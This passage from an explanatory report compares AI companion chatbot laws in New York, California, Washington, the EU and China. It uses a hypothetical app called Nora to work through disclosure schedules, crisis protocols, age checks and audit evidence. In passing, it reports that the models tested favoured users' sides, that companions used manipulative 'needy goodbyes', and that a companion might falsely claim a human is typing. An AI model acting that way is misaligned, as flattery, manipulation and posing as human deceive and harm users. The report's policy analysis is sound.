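New York's first AI companion law, Article 47, took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Operators must also detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*).

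The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot has one of them if it suggests that it feels human emotions, implies a personal relationship with the user, offers personal opinions or flatters the user. Another is using personal information the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

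The law aims to protect minors, but it will also change the product for adults. An operator may provide these features only after an age check shows that the user is not a minor, and it can't accept the user's own claim to be an adult. Every New Yorker will therefore get the child's version of Nora until they pass a check. Lantern must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't need a government document or keeps the user anonymous to Lantern. It must then delete the information from the check almost at once.

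The ban on sycophancy may be impossible to meet in full, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side.

### Washington and the other states

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks whether it is. Tobey and colleagues note that several other states require this only for minors.

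Washington also bans "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, but not with adults. Its examples include simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation, which closely matches the needy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. The examples don't clearly cover the tactic that kept people longest, hinting at something interesting just as they were leaving. A court might still count it, because the list is not exhaustive.

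The next table covers the main laws. Its row on other states draws on Tobey and colleagues, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison (2026) and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Law and start date | What the operator must tell users | Crisis protocol | What it forbids with minors | Who can take action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI, by the first interaction, unless obvious | None in Article 50 | Nothing specific in Article 50 | National authorities |
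| California SB 243: 1 January 2026 | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours until SB 1119 removes this duty | Refer users to a crisis service; publish the protocol | Sexually explicit images, and telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, until SB 1119 removes this duty | Anyone injured by a violation |
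| California SB 1119: mostly 1 July 2027 | Children: that it is an AI, repeated "periodically" in long sessions | For children, a referral, plus an alert to a parent or a direct link to a helpline if the danger is imminent | Romance, claims of emotion, excessive flattery, encouraging emotional reliance, and other listed behaviour | Public prosecutors; a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent |
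| New York Article 47: 5 November 2025 | That the user is not communicating with a human, at the start and every three hours | Detect danger and refer users to a crisis service | Nothing specific | Attorney general |
| New York S9051B: 1 January 2027 | No new notice | No new protocol | Twelve unsafe features | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225: 1 January 2027 | That the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours, or every hour for known minors and on products aimed at minors | Detect danger, including eating disorders; refer users; publish the protocol and the number of referrals | Sexual or suggestive content and manipulative engagement techniques | Attorney general and users |
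| Nine other states: Hawaii now, the rest in 2027 | That the chatbot is an AI. Three-hour reminders for everyone in Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island, and for minors in Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon; in Connecticut, three-hour for adults and hourly for minors | Required in all nine | Varies; Rhode Island has no special rules for minors | Varies; users can sue in Oregon |

Connecticut's rule on minors is unusually strict. An operator may not offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Even if testing shows that such interactions are rare, it can hardly show that a language model is incapable of them, so the rule may keep minors off many companion apps.

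### Federal and Chinese rules

Congress was doing little to regulate AI in late October 2026, and President Trump had warned states not to regulate it, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). One federal bill, the GUARD Act of October 2025, proposed banning companions for minors and requiring an AI notice every 30 minutes. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

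China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft called for services to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user states an intention to die by suicide. Regulators often change drafts after consultation, so an operator with users in China should work from the current text.

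### Four users of one app

Suppose that four people each talk to Nora from 8:00 to 11:30 one evening in January 2027, without a break.

The adult in Sacramento may not be entitled to notice that Nora is an AI, because a reasonable person who installed an app full of AI characters would probably not be misled. The app must still tell this user that AI companions may not suit some minors.

The adult in New York must see a notice at 8:00 and another at 11:00. This user must also pass an age check before Nora can express feelings or mention last week's job interview.

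Lantern must show the 15-year-old in Seattle four notices, at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, if it knows the user's age or aims the app at minors. If the teenager gave a false birth date and Lantern has no other sign of their age, the adult schedule applies and Lantern needs to show only two.

The adult in Berlin must learn that Nora is an AI by the start of their first conversation. If Lantern made this clear months earlier, Article 50 doesn't require it to do so again that evening.

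Lantern would do better to show every user a label at the start and set the timed reminders by location and age. If it gave everyone the Seattle teenager's schedule, it would send adults hourly reminders that no law requires and that may distress some of them.

New York's law does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes, so it is unclear how breaks affect the schedule. Counting time across the whole day is therefore legally safer than restarting the clock after every break.

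### Where compliance fails

The simplest failure is a notice that nobody sees. Most of the state laws require the notice to be "clear and conspicuous", so a line in the terms of service is not enough. A label at the top of a chat can also fail if it scrolls out of view, as Meta's did for Thongbue Wongbandue.

No court appears to have settled how California's "reasonable person" test applies to companion chatbots. An operator could survey its users, but the law doesn't specify what share of them may be mistaken. A user who learned from the app-store page that Nora is an AI may reasonably begin to doubt it if Nora insists that a real woman is typing. Anyone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation. A label would cost almost nothing, but if 10,000 Californians could each prove an injury from one missing notice, Lantern would owe at least $10 million.

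General assistants may fall under only some of these laws. Article 47 applies to a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. The operator of a general assistant could plausibly claim that exemption, even though some people regularly confide in such assistants.

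California exempts a productivity bot only if people use it *only* for productivity, and its definition depends on whether a chatbot is "capable of" meeting social needs. That probably includes a general assistant with a friendly manner and a memory. S9051B is broader, covering any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language. Its exemption for research and technical help applies only to products that cannot answer questions about anything else. One New York law could therefore cover a chatbot that the other does not.

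Knowledge of a user's age is the easiest condition for an operator to exploit. Washington requires hourly reminders only if the operator knows that a user is a minor or the app is aimed at minors. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* explains that the law doesn't define knowledge or require an age check. If a user mentions a ninth-grade teacher, it is unclear whether the operator counts as knowing that the user is a minor. An operator that avoids looking for such clues could end up with fewer duties than one that looks for them.

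California's SB 1119 removes much of this incentive by requiring operators to either determine each user's age or give everyone the child protections. Operators that determine age rely largely on age signals from the device or app store.

### The dispute over scope

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, called S9051B deeply flawed and warned that companies might have to restrict tutoring and coding tools (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that students who cannot afford a private tutor would lose most. It also objected that the bill defines a minor by what the operator actually knows, yet requires the operator to check every user's age.

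Supporters can reply that a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to have feelings. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the bill as a restriction on features that simulate companionship, which would still allow a plain teaching tool. This answers much of the objection, but beyond the features in that description, the bill's text also bars a chatbot from implying a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, so "I'm your maths tutor" could be a violation.

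The rule on memory has worse side effects. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The rule may forbid the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. On its face, it would also stop Nora from asking how a teenager is doing after they expressed suicidal thoughts the night before. New York should follow California, which avoided this problem by leaving information needed for a child's safety out of its definition of memory.

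Critics say both New York's and Washington's laws are vague. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called for objective requirements based on concrete product features. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. It is also unclear whether a single bad reply counts as a violation, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

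California mostly requires "reasonable measures", so a company that tests carefully has a defence when its chatbot occasionally fails. Brinsa prefers New York's focus on what the chatbot tells a child, because a written policy reveals little about what was said in a particular conversation. That criticism is fair, but no operator can guarantee every reply from a language model. A limit on how often a chatbot may fail in a published test would be easier to enforce than either approach.

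Tech:NYC also argues that the New York law may violate the First Amendment. American courts have generally been more willing to let governments require factual disclosures than restrict what companies express, so a notice that Nora is an AI should be fairly safe. The bans on opinions and flattery are more vulnerable to challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, although in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Supporters can argue that the New York law regulates product design and does not suppress ideas. The early ruling on speech in the Garcia case helps them but does not bind other courts.

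In California, the debate was more about cost. The trade group TechNet objected that SB 1119 overlapped with other rules, and a startup group objected to the expense, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law partly addresses both objections. Companies may reuse a similar assessment or audit done for another law, and those with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an independent audit before 2032.

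That exemption is generous. Character.AI's advertising figures imply total revenue of roughly $60 million a year, so the most prominent companion operator would be exempt from audits for years. Yet companion apps did much worse than most general assistants in the crisis tests described earlier. An exemption based on how many children use a product would have matched the risk better.

### Evidence an auditor could demand

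SB 1119 requires the first independent audits by January 2029, or before launch for products released later, and then every two years. The auditor must have access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the work, and the operator must publish a high-level summary. An auditor working for an investor or a cautious operator could ask for the same documentation now.

To test the notices, the auditor could create accounts for the four users above and keep each in conversation for three and a half hours. The times when notices should appear are known in advance, so any missing notice is a clear failure. The auditor should also make screen recordings on a small phone and in voice mode, where a written banner may be useless. To check compliance with Washington's ban on claiming to be human, the auditor could put the *RealityTest* questions to the live product, with its real system prompt and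 persona.

To check the crisis protocol, an auditor needs more than a copy of the published page. Washington and California will both require operators to disclose how many crisis referrals they issued, but a high number may mean that many people were in danger or that the detector raised too many false alarms. The auditor should therefore ask for the detector's error rates and a sample of what users saw after an alarm, with identifying details removed.

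The most useful record on age shows what the operator learned about a user and what it did next. The auditor could search for accounts where someone wrote "I'm 13" or a parent complained, then check whether the operator changed the account. This check would have exposed the failure that testers found in ChatGPT's age prediction.

SB 1119 also requires a risk assessment before each substantial change to a chatbot that is open to children. Comparing the assessment dates with the release log would show whether staff wrote each assessment before or after the change launched.

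The auditor should also ask what the model was rewarded for. None of the notices in the table would tell a user that Lantern rewards Nora in training for how long people keep chatting. But S9051B treats optimising for engagement as an unsafe feature when it overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails, and an operator would find it hard to show that this does not happen without giving the auditor its reward signals and A/B test results.
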